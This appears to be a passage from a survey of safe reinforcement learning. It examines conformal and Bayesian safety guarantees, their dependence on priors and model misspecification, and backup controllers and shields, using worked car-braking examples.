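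*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) applies conformal prediction to a world model. This is a neural network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how that state will change. In the paper's method, LUCID, an adversary alters the predictions to make the outcome as bad as possible, and the controller learns to perform well despite these changes. To keep the adversary realistic, the altered prediction must stay within a certain KL divergence of the original and must not lead to latent states that are unlike the training data.

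Seo and Bajcsy use recorded trajectories to set both limits. They calibrate on the largest error in each trajectory because successive moments in a trajectory depend on one another. The KL limit then has the chosen probability of holding at every step of a new trajectory, as long as the new trajectory is exchangeable with the recorded ones.

In a simulation where a car's steering randomly reversed, LUCID had a failure rate of 3.8 per cent, compared with 11.4 per cent for a controller that used the model's ordinary predictions. It still classified 4.6 per cent of unsafe states as safe, although both limits were calibrated at the 1 per cent level. On a real robot arm, LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent. These are large improvements, but coverage of the model's predictions does not bound the failure rate. The method also solves the game against the adversary only approximately,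 and it replaces the two hard limits with penalties.

The recorded trajectories came from the conditions on which the world model was trained, and a new controller may take the robot outside those conditions. The limit on unfamiliar states makes this harder to notice. It stops the adversary from generating impossible disasters, which would make the controller too cautious to be useful, but it also excludes real dangers missing from the data. If nobody recorded a stop with 700 kg on board, the adversary is unlikely to generate one in which the brakes fade.

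## Bayesian guarantees and their dependence on the prior

Bayesian methods let a designer assign a probability to a danger that she thinks is unlikely and that appears nowhere in the recorded data, such as brakes that fade under a heavy load. She gives each possible version of the dynamics a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability of the observed data under that version, and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities. Under a Bayesian safety guarantee, the probability of a violation, averaged over the posterior, is at most δ.

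### Fixed data or a fixed world

*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) contrasts the Bayesian guarantee, which treats the data as fixed, with the frequentist one, which treats the dynamics as fixed. A 95 per cent credible interval therefore contains the true value with 95 per cent posterior probability, while a 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value for 95 per cent of data sets, whatever that value is.

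Suppose a designer is 99 per cent sure that a new type of brake gives b = 8, and assigns a 1 per cent probability to a flaw that reduces b to 4. If the car brakes 26 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, the Bayesian probability of a collision is 1 per cent. But if the flaw is real, every car with this brake hits the obstacle at 13.9 m/s on every approach. A fleet of 10,000 cars has an expected 100 collisions on its first approach, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000. A guarantee that had to hold in each fixed world would rule this policy out.

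A confidence bound can also fail by exceeding a known physical limit. The earlier procedure averages 25 brake tests and subtracts 0.33. If the tyres cannot deliver more than 9 m/s² but the tests happen to average 9.4, the controller plans for an impossible 9.07. The procedure is still valid, because such data sets are among the 5 per cent on which it may fail. A prior that excluded values above 9 would have prevented this mistake.

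### Getting back to the start

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, apply a Bayesian guarantee to exploration. They call a policy safe if, when somebody ends the experiment, the system can return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability, averaged over the learner's belief about the dynamics. For a helicopter learning to fly, this means being able to land. A single return policy has to achieve this average, even if every possible world has some way back, because the learner may not know which way is right.

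The learner also cannot replace its belief with a single average model. Suppose the parking brake of a car rolling down a ramp either always works or never works, with probability 1/2 each. In the average model, each attempt to brake succeeds with probability 1/2, so the probability that ten attempts all fail is about 0.1 per cent. The real probability is 50 per cent, because all ten attempts have the same result. Moldovan and Abbeel construct a similar case.

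They prove that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard. Their algorithm therefore uses the average model but subtracts a penalty at each step for disagreement between the possible models. On the ramp, the penalty is 1/2 per attempt, which lowers the computed chance of stopping from 1/2, its true value, to zero. This estimate is conservative, but it may lead the algorithm to reject useful policies that are safe enough.

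### What the constraint averages over

Suppose the posterior probability is 90 per cent that the brakes are sound, 9 per cent that they are worn and 1 per cent that they are faulty. The designer wants at most a 1 per cent chance of a collision per trip and has three policies to choose from.

| Probability of a collision | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sound brakes | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
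| With worn brakes | 0.1% | 5% | 0 |
| With faulty brakes | 60% | 5% | 4% |
| Average over the posterior | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| Average over the worst 5% of the posterior | 12.1% | 5% | 0.8% |

A constraint on posterior expected cost accepts all three policies. A chance constraint over models requires the policy to meet the limit with a posterior probability of at least, say, 95 per cent. It accepts A and C, which meet the limit unless the brakes are faulty, and rejects B, which meets it with a probability of 90 per cent. It does not account for how dangerous A is if the brakes are faulty, which has a probability of 1 per cent. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) gives a version of this constraint in which a new policy must, with high posterior probability, perform nearly as well as an existing one.

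Petrik and Russell approximate such a constraint by a worst case over an uncertainty set built from posterior samples. They point out that the set only needs to contain dynamics that are at least as bad as the true dynamics for the policy the algorithm finally chooses. The set can therefore leave out the true dynamics and be smaller than a credible region.

The last row of the table gives the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a risk measure that accounts for severity by averaging over the worst cases. Only policy C keeps it within 1 per cent. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR to the total reward of an episode, which protects against both bad luck and a wrong model. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to the posterior over models and shows that the resulting caution shrinks in proportion to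 1/√N, where N is the number of data points.

All these criteria depend on the posterior probabilities. If the designer had assigned faulty brakes a probability of 0.01 per cent and added the difference to sound brakes, policy A's CVaR would be 0.2 per cent and A would pass every Bayesian test here. All three policies violate a worst-case constraint over the three kinds of brakes.

### Sampling models from the posterior

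Exact averages over a posterior are usually too hard to compute, so many algorithms draw sample models from it. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) presents one such algorithm, LAMBDA. It draws several neural network models from an approximate posterior, then estimates a policy's reward from the most optimistic sample and its cost from the most pessimistic one. The optimistic estimate encourages exploration, and the pessimistic one is meant to keep the policy within its cost budget.

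In tests on six simulated tasks with camera images, LAMBDA was the only method compared whose final policies met the cost limit on every task. But it starts with random actions or existing data, and its total cost during training was similar to the baseline's. As and colleagues leave safety during learning as an open question. They also assume that the true model is among those the posterior can produce.

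Sampling only a few models limits the pessimism. Five samples have a 95 per cent chance of missing a fault whose posterior probability is 1 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance of including it takes 299. Vignola and colleagues also sample models, but they tighten the cost budget to cover the gap between the true dynamics and the nearest sample. With enough samples, their guarantee holds for every dynamics function f that meets their assumptions, rather than on average over the sampling distribution.

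Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2023), in *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, draw one model per episode and plan as if it were true. They tighten the budget by an amount that shrinks over time, and prove that the expected total cost above the budget stays below a constant, however many episodes the learner runs. Their algorithm doesn't need a safe initial policy, but every model in the prior must allow some policy whose cost is below the budget by a known amount.

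This guarantee is weaker than it may sound because it averages over the prior and lets episodes below the budget offset episodes above it. The constant can also be very large. Suppose the earlier car, with 100 states and four brake settings, has ten-step episodes, a cost of at most 1 per step, and a known slack of 1. Ignoring numerical factors, the bound allows the equivalent of 40 million episodes at maximum cost.

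Two newer papers build the posterior into the controller in other ways. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses Bayes-adaptive planning, which treats the learner's current belief as part of the state so plans can account for future learning. One version also checks the probability that the next action leads directly to an unsafe state. For a car at 20 m/s that acts every 0.1 seconds, this check alone would detect a collision only in the last 2 metres. *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) instead uses a condition that keeps the system inside a safe set at all times, with posterior probability at least 1 − η.

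### One hundred trials without a failure

Suppose a car has approached an obstacle 100 times without hitting it, and each approach has the same unknown probability p of ending in a collision. A common prior for p is the beta distribution, Beta(α, β). After k collisions in n approaches, the posterior is Beta(α + k, β + n − k), and its mean is (α + k)/(α + β + n).

| | Beta(1, 1) prior | Beta(0.1, 10) prior |
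|---|---|---|
| Mean before the trials | 50% | 0.99% |
| Mean after 100 trials with no failure | 0.98% | 0.09% |
| 95% credible upper limit after those trials | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| Mean if one of the 100 trials had failed | 2.0% | 1.0% |

With the same data, the two priors give estimated failure rates that differ by a factor of 11. Beta(1, 1) gives every value of p the same density. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses it and describes this approach as common in safety applications. A designer who starts from Beta(1, 1) would need about 1,000 more failure-free trials to reach the 0.09 per cent that the other prior gives now.

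A single failure would reduce the factor from 11 to 2. More trials without a failure would not help, because the ratio of the two means approaches 10. Priors therefore matter most for systems that almost never fail, which are the systems safety engineers hope to build.

The credible limit from Beta(0.1, 10) is also far from being a confidence limit. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, 37 per cent of 100-trial test series contain no failure. After each of those series, the designer would be 95 per cent sure, wrongly, that the rate is below about 0.5 per cent.

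Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that choosing a complete prior for convenience adds assumptions that nobody can justify. Their alternative is conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs she can defend. The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable conclusion among all those consistent with these beliefs.

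Suppose the assessor is 80 per cent sure, before the trials, that p is at most 0.1 per cent, and wants to know whether it is at most 1 per cent. The least favourable prior puts 80 per cent of the probability at 0.1 per cent and the other 20 per cent just above 1 per cent. After 100 trials without a failure, the probability that p is within the limit is

0.8 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ / (0.8 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ + 0.2 × 0.99¹⁰⁰) = 91%

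The two beta priors give 64 and 98 per cent. With this method, 173 trials without a failure are enough for 95 per cent confidence in the Bayesian sense, while the classical calculation needs 299. The assessor can run 126 fewer trials only if she can justify the 80 per cent, for example from the record of similar systems that passed the same checks.

### When the prior leaves out the truth

If the prior assigns zero probability to a version of the dynamics, the posterior does too, whatever the data are. Suppose a designer's prior for the braking deceleration b is uniform between 6 and 9 m/s², but the true value is 5. After 1,000 tests that average 5.0, each with a Gaussian error of standard deviation 1, the posterior mean is 6.001 and the credible interval is extremely narrow. Relying on this estimate at 30 m/s, the car starts braking about 75 metres from the obstacle and hits it at 12 m/s.

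For a continuous quantity such as b, every exact value has a prior probability of zero, so theorems instead require the prior to put some probability near the true value. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes a prior with positive density over all possible transition probabilities. This prior doesn't exclude any particular set of transition probabilities, but it still excludes a car whose brakes weaken as they heat up, unless the state includes brake temperature.

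A model class is misspecified if none of its members generated the data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews proofs that, under certain conditions, the posterior then settles on the member with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. But the posterior's credible intervals are no longer confidence sets. More data reduce the influence of the prior but generally cannot correct the error in the model.

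For example, suppose an intermittent fault reduces b from 8 to 4 in one stop out of ten. The designer assumes that b is constant and treats all variation as measurement error with a standard deviation of 1. After 10,000 stops, the posterior settles around 7.6, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 7.58 to 7.62. If the car uses 7.58 to decide when to brake at 25 m/s, it starts braking 41 metres from the obstacle, and one approach in ten ends in a collision at 17 m/s.

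The posterior may not even settle on the best available model. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) show this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, using data that have no trend. About half of the points scatter randomly around zero, and the others all share one input and have an output of exactly zero. For a car, these easy points might be records made while it was parked. The candidate models, which include polynomials in one version, all assume the same amount of noise everywhere. A flat line predicts best among them, but as the data increase, the posterior moves towards increasingly complicated models that predict badly.

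Grünwald and van Ommen address this problem by raising the likelihood to a power below 1, called the learning rate, so that each observation changes the posterior less. Their algorithm chooses the learning rate from the data. In the polynomial example, it chose about 0.4 and predicted well. They say further study is needed to determine whether real data cause the same problem. A lower learning rate would not help the designer who excluded b = 5, because it cannot give probability to a value whose prior probability was zero.

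### Bounds from a Bayesian oracle

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a posterior over theories to derive bounds on the probability of harm that hold in a fixed world. The list of theories is finite or countably infinite, and each theory gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. The paper assumes that one theory on the list generated the data and that its prior probability is above zero. A guardrail blocks an action if the bound on its probability of harm is too high.

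The first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution and that all the theories differ. Under these assumptions, the posterior probability of the true theory tends to 1 as observations accumulate. After enough observations, the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm predicts at least as much harm as the true theory, but the theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough.

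A learner's actions affect what it observes, so Bengio and colleagues also prove a result without independence. They show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior probability. This makes the following procedure possible:

1. Rank the theories by posterior probability.
2. Keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all higher-ranked theories.
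3. Use the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts.

If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the result is never below the true probability of harm, at any time and for any action. This is a worst-case guarantee over an uncertainty set that can shrink as evidence arrives. To choose α, the designer has to know a lower bound on the true theory's prior probability.

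Suppose faulty brakes have a prior probability of 0.1 per cent and δ is 5 per cent. Then α must be below 0.005 per cent, so the designer picks 0.004 per cent. If sound brakes always pass a certain test and faulty ones pass half the time, the theory that the brakes are faulty stays in the set after four passes and leaves it after five. If its prior probability had been one in a million, it would never have been in the set, and the guarantee would not have covered a car with faulty brakes.

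Bengio and colleagues also show that the posterior can fail to converge when the true theory has zero prior probability. Suppose a car skids in half of its stops on some surface, but the designer considers only skid rates of 40 and 60 per cent. After 1,000 stops, 516 skids would be unremarkable, yet they would make the odds about 430,000 to one in favour of 60 per cent. As the stops continue, the posterior will swing between near certainty in one wrong theory and near certainty in the other, infinitely often.

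The experiment tested the guardrails on a game with ten options, in which a reward above a threshold causes an explosion and ends the episode. The hidden rule that set the average rewards was one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities, so a guarantee with δ = 5 per cent again requires α below about 0.005 per cent. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1. The true rule was drawn from the same prior that the guardrail used, so the experiment did not test what happens when the prior is wrong.

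The bound also applies to one action at a time, so risks can add up over an episode. Bengio and colleagues list several open problems, including how to compute the posteriors, how to allow for errors in computing them, and how to avoid requiring a single theory to be right about everything.

### The case for stating a prior

Defenders of Bayesian methods can reply that the other guarantees depend on similar judgements. Setting the RKHS norm bound B to 3.5 excludes every function with a higher norm, and assuming that p_min is 1 per cent excludes every rarer transition. These constants can be harder to question than a prior that gives a brake flaw a probability of 1 per cent, because a brake engineer can dispute that figure and repeat the calculation with her own.

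Small errors in a prior also have limited effects on average. If the designer's prior differs from the right one by at most ε in total variation, the overall probability of a violation is at most ε higher than she calculated. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) proves a related result for posterior sampling, whose expected reward over H steps changes by at most about H²ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. A "right" prior makes most sense for a large fleet, where engineers can count how many cars have each fault. They have no such frequency to check for a flaw that all the cars share.

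The argument for openness is weaker when nobody can interpret the prior. LAMBDA's posterior is over the weights of a neural network, and an engineer cannot easily tell what a prior on those weights implies about wet brakes. With a simple prior, she can at least check whether the conclusion depends on it. For example, if the highest acceptable mean failure rate is 0.5 per cent, the car with 100 successful trials passes under Beta(0.1, 10) but fails under Beta(1, 1).

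## Safe initial policies and backup controllers

A prior or an uncertainty set describes how a car's brakes might behave, but it does not supply a safe first action. The learner also needs a safe policy to follow before it has any data, and a backup controller to take over when the learner cannot show that its own action is safe. Designers provide this starting knowledge in five forms.

| What the designer supplies | What it must guarantee | Under which dynamics | From which states |
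|---|---|---|---|
| Safe state | A known action keeps the system there without violating a constraint | Every member of the uncertainty set | That state only |
| Safe set | A known controller avoids every violation from then on | Every member of the uncertainty set | Every state in the set |
| Safe initial policy | The policy satisfies the constraints, often only as a limit on expected cost | The true dynamics, or every member of the uncertainty set | The states where runs begin |
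| Stabilising controller | The state stays bounded or returns to a target | The true dynamics | States near the target, or all states if the system is linear |
| Prior data | Nothing directly, but the data must support a model from which the learner can derive a safe policy | The true dynamics at the time of recording | States and actions close to the recorded ones |

A policy that is safe at the start of a run may not be a good backup controller in the middle of one. A parked car is in a safe state, and if its brakes deliver at least 6 m/s², all the states with d ≥ v²/12 form a safe set. A safe initial policy may keep the car safe from far fewer states. Suppose a cautious policy always brakes at 3 m/s². From 100 metres away at 20 m/s, it stops the car after 67 metres. But if it takes over from a learner at the same speed only 40 metres from the obstacle, the car hits the obstacle at 12.6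 m/s.

A stabilising controller may still violate constraints. For example, a cruise control that always settles at 20 m/s is stabilising, even if it first overshoots to 23 m/s and breaks a 22 m/s limit.

### How a certified region grows

A learner that never leaves its starting policies may learn nothing useful, so it has to extend the guarantee to new ones. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, present an algorithm that does this for whole policies. The designer supplies at least one policy whose expected cost over a run is within the budget d under the true dynamics. The algorithm also learns a calibrated model, from which it computes P(π′), the highest expected cost of a certified policy π′ under any dynamics that are still plausible. It then adds a new policy π to the certified set if some π′ in the set satisfies

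P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

D limits how much more π could cost than π′. If Δ is the difference between the two policies' actions in a given state, D is the expected sum, over the T steps of a run under π′, of

min(L_c|Δ|, 2C) + T × C × min(L_f|Δ|/σ, 1)

C is the highest cost per step, L_c and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The first term covers the change in cost at that step. The second covers the chance that the changed action leads to a different next state, multiplied by the highest possible cost of a whole run.

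Suppose a run has ten steps, C and L_c are 1, and L_f and σ are both 0.1. If a new policy brakes x m/s² harder than a certified one in every state, then D = 10 × (x + 10x) = 110x. With a budget of 2 and a certified policy whose cost is at most 0.5, x can be at most 0.014. For a run of 100 steps with the same budget, x can be at most 0.00015. The certified set can therefore grow only in very small increments.

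As the model improves, P(π′) falls towards the policy's true cost, so more policies can be certified. ActSafe first runs a fixed number of episodes with certified policies chosen to visit the most uncertain states, and only then starts to maximise reward. It separates the two stages because a learner that only seeks reward may never collect the data needed to certify a better policy. For example, a car that gets the most reward at its highest certified speed might drive at that speed forever, even if a few slower tests of its steering would have allowed it to certify a better route.

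Even thorough exploration may never reach a better region that is disconnected from the one where it starts. Suppose the car can steer around an obstacle on either side, the right-hand route is shorter, and the initial policy passes on the left. If the policy changes gradually from the left-hand route to the right-hand one, at some point it steers the car straight into the obstacle. ActSafe adds only policies that are close to certified ones, so it cannot cross a wide gap like this.

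Prajapat and colleagues use a different test, which accepts any policy that is safe under all plausible dynamics, however different it is from earlier ones. Data from the left side of the road might be enough to certify the right-hand route directly if both sides have the same surface, but may not help if the right side is gravel. Their theorem therefore guarantees only that the learner will eventually certify the safe policies that keep a small margin from every constraint and are connected to its starting set by a continuous path of safe policies.

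### Returnability

A learner can often check one action at a time instead of certifying a complete policy in advance. It takes an action only if the backup controller would still work from every state the action may lead to, a condition called returnability.

Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s, its brakes deliver at least 6 m/s², and it chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. If it holds its speed for one step, it travels 2 metres and then needs 33.3 metres to stop, so it needs at least 35.3 metres of clear road. If it accelerates at 3 m/s² instead, it reaches 20.3 m/s and needs 36.4 metres in total. With 36.5 metres of clear road, it may accelerate if the accelerator delivers exactly 3 m/s². If the accelerator might deliver 4 m/s², the car could need 36.7 metres, so accelerating is no longer acceptable.

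The safety proof is by induction. Before taking each action, the learner shows that the backup would work from wherever the action leads. It can show this without making the car brake. If no new action passes the test at the next step, the learner uses the backup, which it has already shown will work from there.

Prajapat and colleagues' controller plans several steps ahead. The plan must satisfy the constraints and end in the known safe set under all plausible dynamics. The controller carries out the first part of the plan and then makes a new one, so the car may stay outside the safe set for a long time. The method also needs no resets, whereas ActSafe relies on somebody returning the car to a starting position after every run.

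The same plans also make the learner explore, because each one must reach a poorly understood state under at least one plausible version of the dynamics. The car either reaches that state and measures something new, or ends up somewhere else, which shows that this version of the dynamics was wrong. The backup remains available throughout.

### SOOPER's switching rule

Wendl and colleagues' algorithm SOOPER applies a similar idea to a budget for expected cost. Its cautious policy, called the prior policy, might come from a simulator or recorded data. Before each action, the algorithm estimates the cost of taking that action and then following the prior policy for the rest of the run. It calculates this estimate with the nominal model and adds a penalty of λ times the model's uncertainty at each step, because finding the worst plausible dynamics exactly would be too hard. If the cost so far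 plus this estimate reaches the budget, the prior policy takes over until the run ends.

For example, consider a car with a cost budget of 10, where each step too close to an obstacle adds a cost of 1 and costs are not discounted. The car has already incurred a cost of 5. The nominal model predicts a further cost of 3 if the learner acts once more and the prior policy then takes over, and the uncertainty penalty is 2.5. The total of 10.5 exceeds the budget, so the prior policy takes over immediately. If later data reduce the penalty to 1, the total in the same situation will be 9 and the learner may continue.

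The learner improves its policy in a simulation based on the learned model. A simulated run ends as soon as the prior policy would take over, and the learner then receives a conservative estimate of the reward the prior policy would have collected. This gives the learner an incentive to avoid the switch when staying in control would yield more reward. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages exploration, so SOOPER does not need ActSafe's separate exploration stage.

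Wendl and colleagues' theorem that expected cost stays within budget in every episode has five assumptions:

- The noise is Gaussian, independent from step to step, and of known size.
- The dynamics, reward and cost have known Lipschitz constants.
- The dynamics have a known limit on their RKHS norm.
- The learned model is calibrated in every episode.
- The prior policy meets the budget from the starting states under every member of the initial uncertainty set.

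The theorem also prescribes the size of the penalty:

λ = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) × β/σ

Here n is the number of state coordinates, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, β is the multiplier that sets the width of the confidence band, and C is the larger of the highest cost per step and the highest kernel value. For a car with two coordinates, γ = 0.99, C = 1, σ = 0.2 and β = 7 (the valid multiplier in the earlier delivery-car example), λ is about 8,400. With a budget of 0.01 collisions per run, the prior policy would take over if the uncertainty at a single step reached about one millionth.

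The switching rule also has a problem when outcomes are random, because it counts the costs the car has already incurred but not the risks it has already taken. Suppose the budget is 0.01 collisions per run, and at every step the learner proposes an action with a 0.9 per cent risk of a collision. The prior policy would add no further risk, so the rule estimates 0.009 collisions for the run, which is within the budget, and permits the action. If there is no collision, the cost so far is still zero and the rule permits the same action again. Over 100 steps, the probability of a collision is about 60 per cent.

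SOOPER's proof bounds the cost after a switch by an average calculated one step earlier, but the switch happens mainly after bad outcomes, which cost more than that average. The shield from Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids this error because it sets a budget for every possible next state in advance. SOOPER's rule is sound when each action has only one possible outcome under the true dynamics, even if the learner does not yet know what that outcome is.

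### The race-car experiment

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The car acted 60 times a second, and both its controls and the motion-capture system that tracked it had delays. The prior policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics, and SOOPER then continued learning on the real car. In five runs with different random seeds, the final policy earned about twice the prior policy's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout training.

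SOOPER also met its constraints in five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the prior policy was trained on. In another test, the prior policy was learned from 2 million recorded steps of a navigation task, and SOOPER again improved on that policy while meeting the constraint.

These results are good evidence that a cautious policy from an imperfect simulator can be a useful starting point. They do not test the theorem, because its uncertainty bound comes from a Gaussian process with a known norm limit, while the experiments used the disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks. Wendl and colleagues report that these estimates were reliable in practice, but no theorem guarantees that the true dynamics lie within them. The constraint also limits only average cost, so the car could satisfy it and still sometimes touch a tyre.

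### Recovery-based shielding

A limit on average cost is too weak for tasks where a single violation is unacceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead requires every state in a run to be safe with high probability. The designer supplies a linear backup controller and an invariant set, a set of safe states that the system never leaves while the backup is in control. The rest of the dynamics may be unknown.

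The shield checks each action that the learner proposes in four steps:

1. It uses a Gaussian process to predict the next state, with an ellipsoid around the prediction to represent the uncertainty.
2. It predicts what would happen if the backup then controlled the system for N steps, computing a new ellipsoid for each step.
3. It checks that every ellipsoid lies among the safe states and that the last one lies inside the invariant set.
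4. If so, it lets the learner act. Otherwise the backup acts.

The learner can therefore go far beyond the invariant set as long as it can get back. Calculating the ellipsoids from formulas takes much less computation than checking a recovery by simulating random outcomes, which would require about 46,000 samples to establish a failure probability of at most 0.01 per cent with 99 per cent confidence.

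Goodall and Belardinelli prove that if each check has a failure probability of at most ε, a run of T steps is safe with probability at least 1 − Tε. With ε = 0.01 per cent and 200 steps, the bound is 98 per cent. The result also assumes that the Gaussian process is calibrated and that the predicted states follow a nearly Gaussian distribution. In statistical tests, the distributions were mostly close to Gaussian for the cart and pole, but often not after several steps in the obstacle-avoidance tasks.

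The 98 per cent figure is also too optimistic as a strict bound. The shield applies the 0.01 per cent limit to each predicted step of a recovery, while the theorem assumes it covers the whole recovery. If a recovery takes 20 steps, the risks add up to at most 0.2 per cent per check, and the bound for a run of 200 steps falls to 60 per cent. The true probability of staying safe may be much higher than this bound.

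Over five repetitions of Goodall and Belardinelli's ten simulated tasks, all the shielded policies were safe at the end of training. Some violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian process was calibrated. The guarantee did not apply during that period, when a learner is most likely to make mistakes.

ActSafe, SOOPER and the recovery-based shield therefore use their starting knowledge in different ways:

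| | ActSafe | SOOPER | Recovery-based shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | At least one policy within budget | A cautious policy within budget under every initially plausible model | A backup controller and an invariant set |
| What the constraint limits | Expected cost of a run | Expected cost of a run | Probability of ever leaving the safe states |
| When the learner loses control | Never during a run, because it uses only certified policies | When the estimated total cost reaches the budget | When the backup might not recover |
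| Can the learner regain control in the same run? | Not applicable | No | Yes |

### Where the first knowledge comes from

As and colleagues suggest getting the initial policies from a simulator or from demonstrations. Wendl and colleagues describe a simulator whose predictions differ from reality by no more than a known limit at every state and action. A designer can then train a policy to be safe under the worst dynamics within that limit. But somebody has to determine the limit, and comparing the simulator with safe runs gives little evidence of how wrong it is in dangerous ones.

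The recovery-based shield learns "unknown" dynamics, but Goodall and Belardinelli computed its linear backup controllers from the simulated tasks' own equations. For most of the tasks, they also calculated or derived the invariant set from those equations. This is a reasonable way to test the shield by itself, but it does not show that an engineer without the equations could build the backup.

The hardest task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose state consists of 11 numbers. Goodall and Belardinelli tested each candidate invariant set with 256 simulated runs and enlarged the set until a test failed. This is much weaker than a proof, because even if all 256 runs succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The resulting set was also tiny, and the shield overrode the learner at every step. The robot earned the full reward of 1,000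 for staying upright but nothing for hopping forward.

Dyna-SAuR, an algorithm by Eisele and colleagues, trains its safety filter in a model learned from initial data instead of requiring a backup controller or a safe set. The region in which the learner may operate expands as it collects more data.

However, those initial data, which the researchers collected without safety constraints, came from existing controllers. A standard stabilising controller produced the data for the cart balancing a pole, and a partly trained walking policy produced the data for the two-legged walker. Dyna-SAuR does not use these controllers afterwards and could start from other recordings. But if a system falls over without control, recording more than falls requires a fairly good controller. The walker needed far more data than the cart because its filter has to assess large parts of a six-dimensional action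 space, including many actions that a sensible controller would never choose.

Eisele and colleagues state that safety in the model carries over to the real system only where the model is accurate. They tested this for the cart on two grids of 6,561 states each, trying 32 random actions in every state. Wherever the model counted as certain, its one-step prediction error was below 0.01. This is a strong check, but it requires a simulator that can start in any state, and on a real car many of the tests would have to start just before a crash.

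### Does a backup only move the assumption?

A backup controller may not remove the need to know the dynamics. If the designer verifies the backup on the same model that the learner uses, the theorem still depends entirely on that model, just as the first braking example depended on b = 8.

A common argument for backup controllers is that a simple controller in a small region is much easier to verify than a neural network that keeps changing. Goodall and Belardinelli make this point about linear backups. The proof also does not depend on what the learner does, so the designer needs to verify the backup only once. For a car, the claim might be that full braking from 10 m/s always stops it within 9 metres. This requires only that the brakes slow the car by at least about 5.6 m/s², and engineers can test the claim on an empty track without the learner's model. If 299 independent stops all succeed,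 they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such stops would fail.

This reply is convincing for the region the engineers tested, but the learner is useful mainly outside it. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 35 metres from the obstacle. The learned model predicts a deceleration of 8 m/s², so the car should slow to 10 m/s after 18.75 metres and have 16.25 metres left, well over the 9 it needs to stop. But if the brakes deliver only 5 m/s² at speeds above 10 m/s, the car takes 30 metres to slow to 10 m/s. Although the engineers' claim about stopping from 10 m/s is true, only 5 metres are left, and the car hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s even if the brakes deliver 8 m/s² from then on.

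With a verified backup, tests can establish what happens inside the small region, but returning to it still depends on the model. If the designer does not trust the model outside the region, the learner has to stay inside, and a very small region can leave it as restricted as the Hopper robot. Even so, an independently tested backup reduces the number of claims that rest on the model and prevents one wrong number from invalidating every claim at once.

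### The cost of starting without one

A pole balanced on a cart, unlike a parked car, falls if nobody controls it while its designer looks for a safe policy. Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, study how much regret a learner incurs when it must control such a system without being given a stabilising controller. The learner has to control an unknown linear system in a single run, with no resets and no simulator. Their algorithm's regret is the sum of a term that grows more slowly than the number of steps and a start-up term that is exponential in the size of the system. They also prove that every algorithm incurs an exponential start-up loss in the worst case, even if it randomises and there is no noise.

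A simplified example shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose the state doubles at every step unless the controller counteracts it, and the learner needs about one step per dimension to learn how its actions affect the state. With 10 dimensions, the state grows about a thousandfold in that time, and with 20 dimensions, about a millionfold. A stabilising controller keeps the state bounded while the learner takes measurements.

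In a regret bound, the loss from the start-up phase matters less as the run gets longer, because that phase happens only once. A safety violation cannot be averaged out this way. If a pole starts a tenth of a degree from vertical and its angle grows a thousandfold, it has fallen over, and good control afterwards cannot undo the fall.

A known safe policy makes a similar difference for CMDPs with finitely many states. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) consider a learner that knows a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget. They prove that, with high probability, it can satisfy the constraint in all K episodes while the reward it loses grows only in proportion to √K, up to logarithmic factors. If such a policy exists but the learner does not know it, their algorithm can keep the total violation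 below a constant but not at zero.

This result shows that a strictly safe policy is enough, and the two-world argument explains why a learner cannot simply do without such knowledge.

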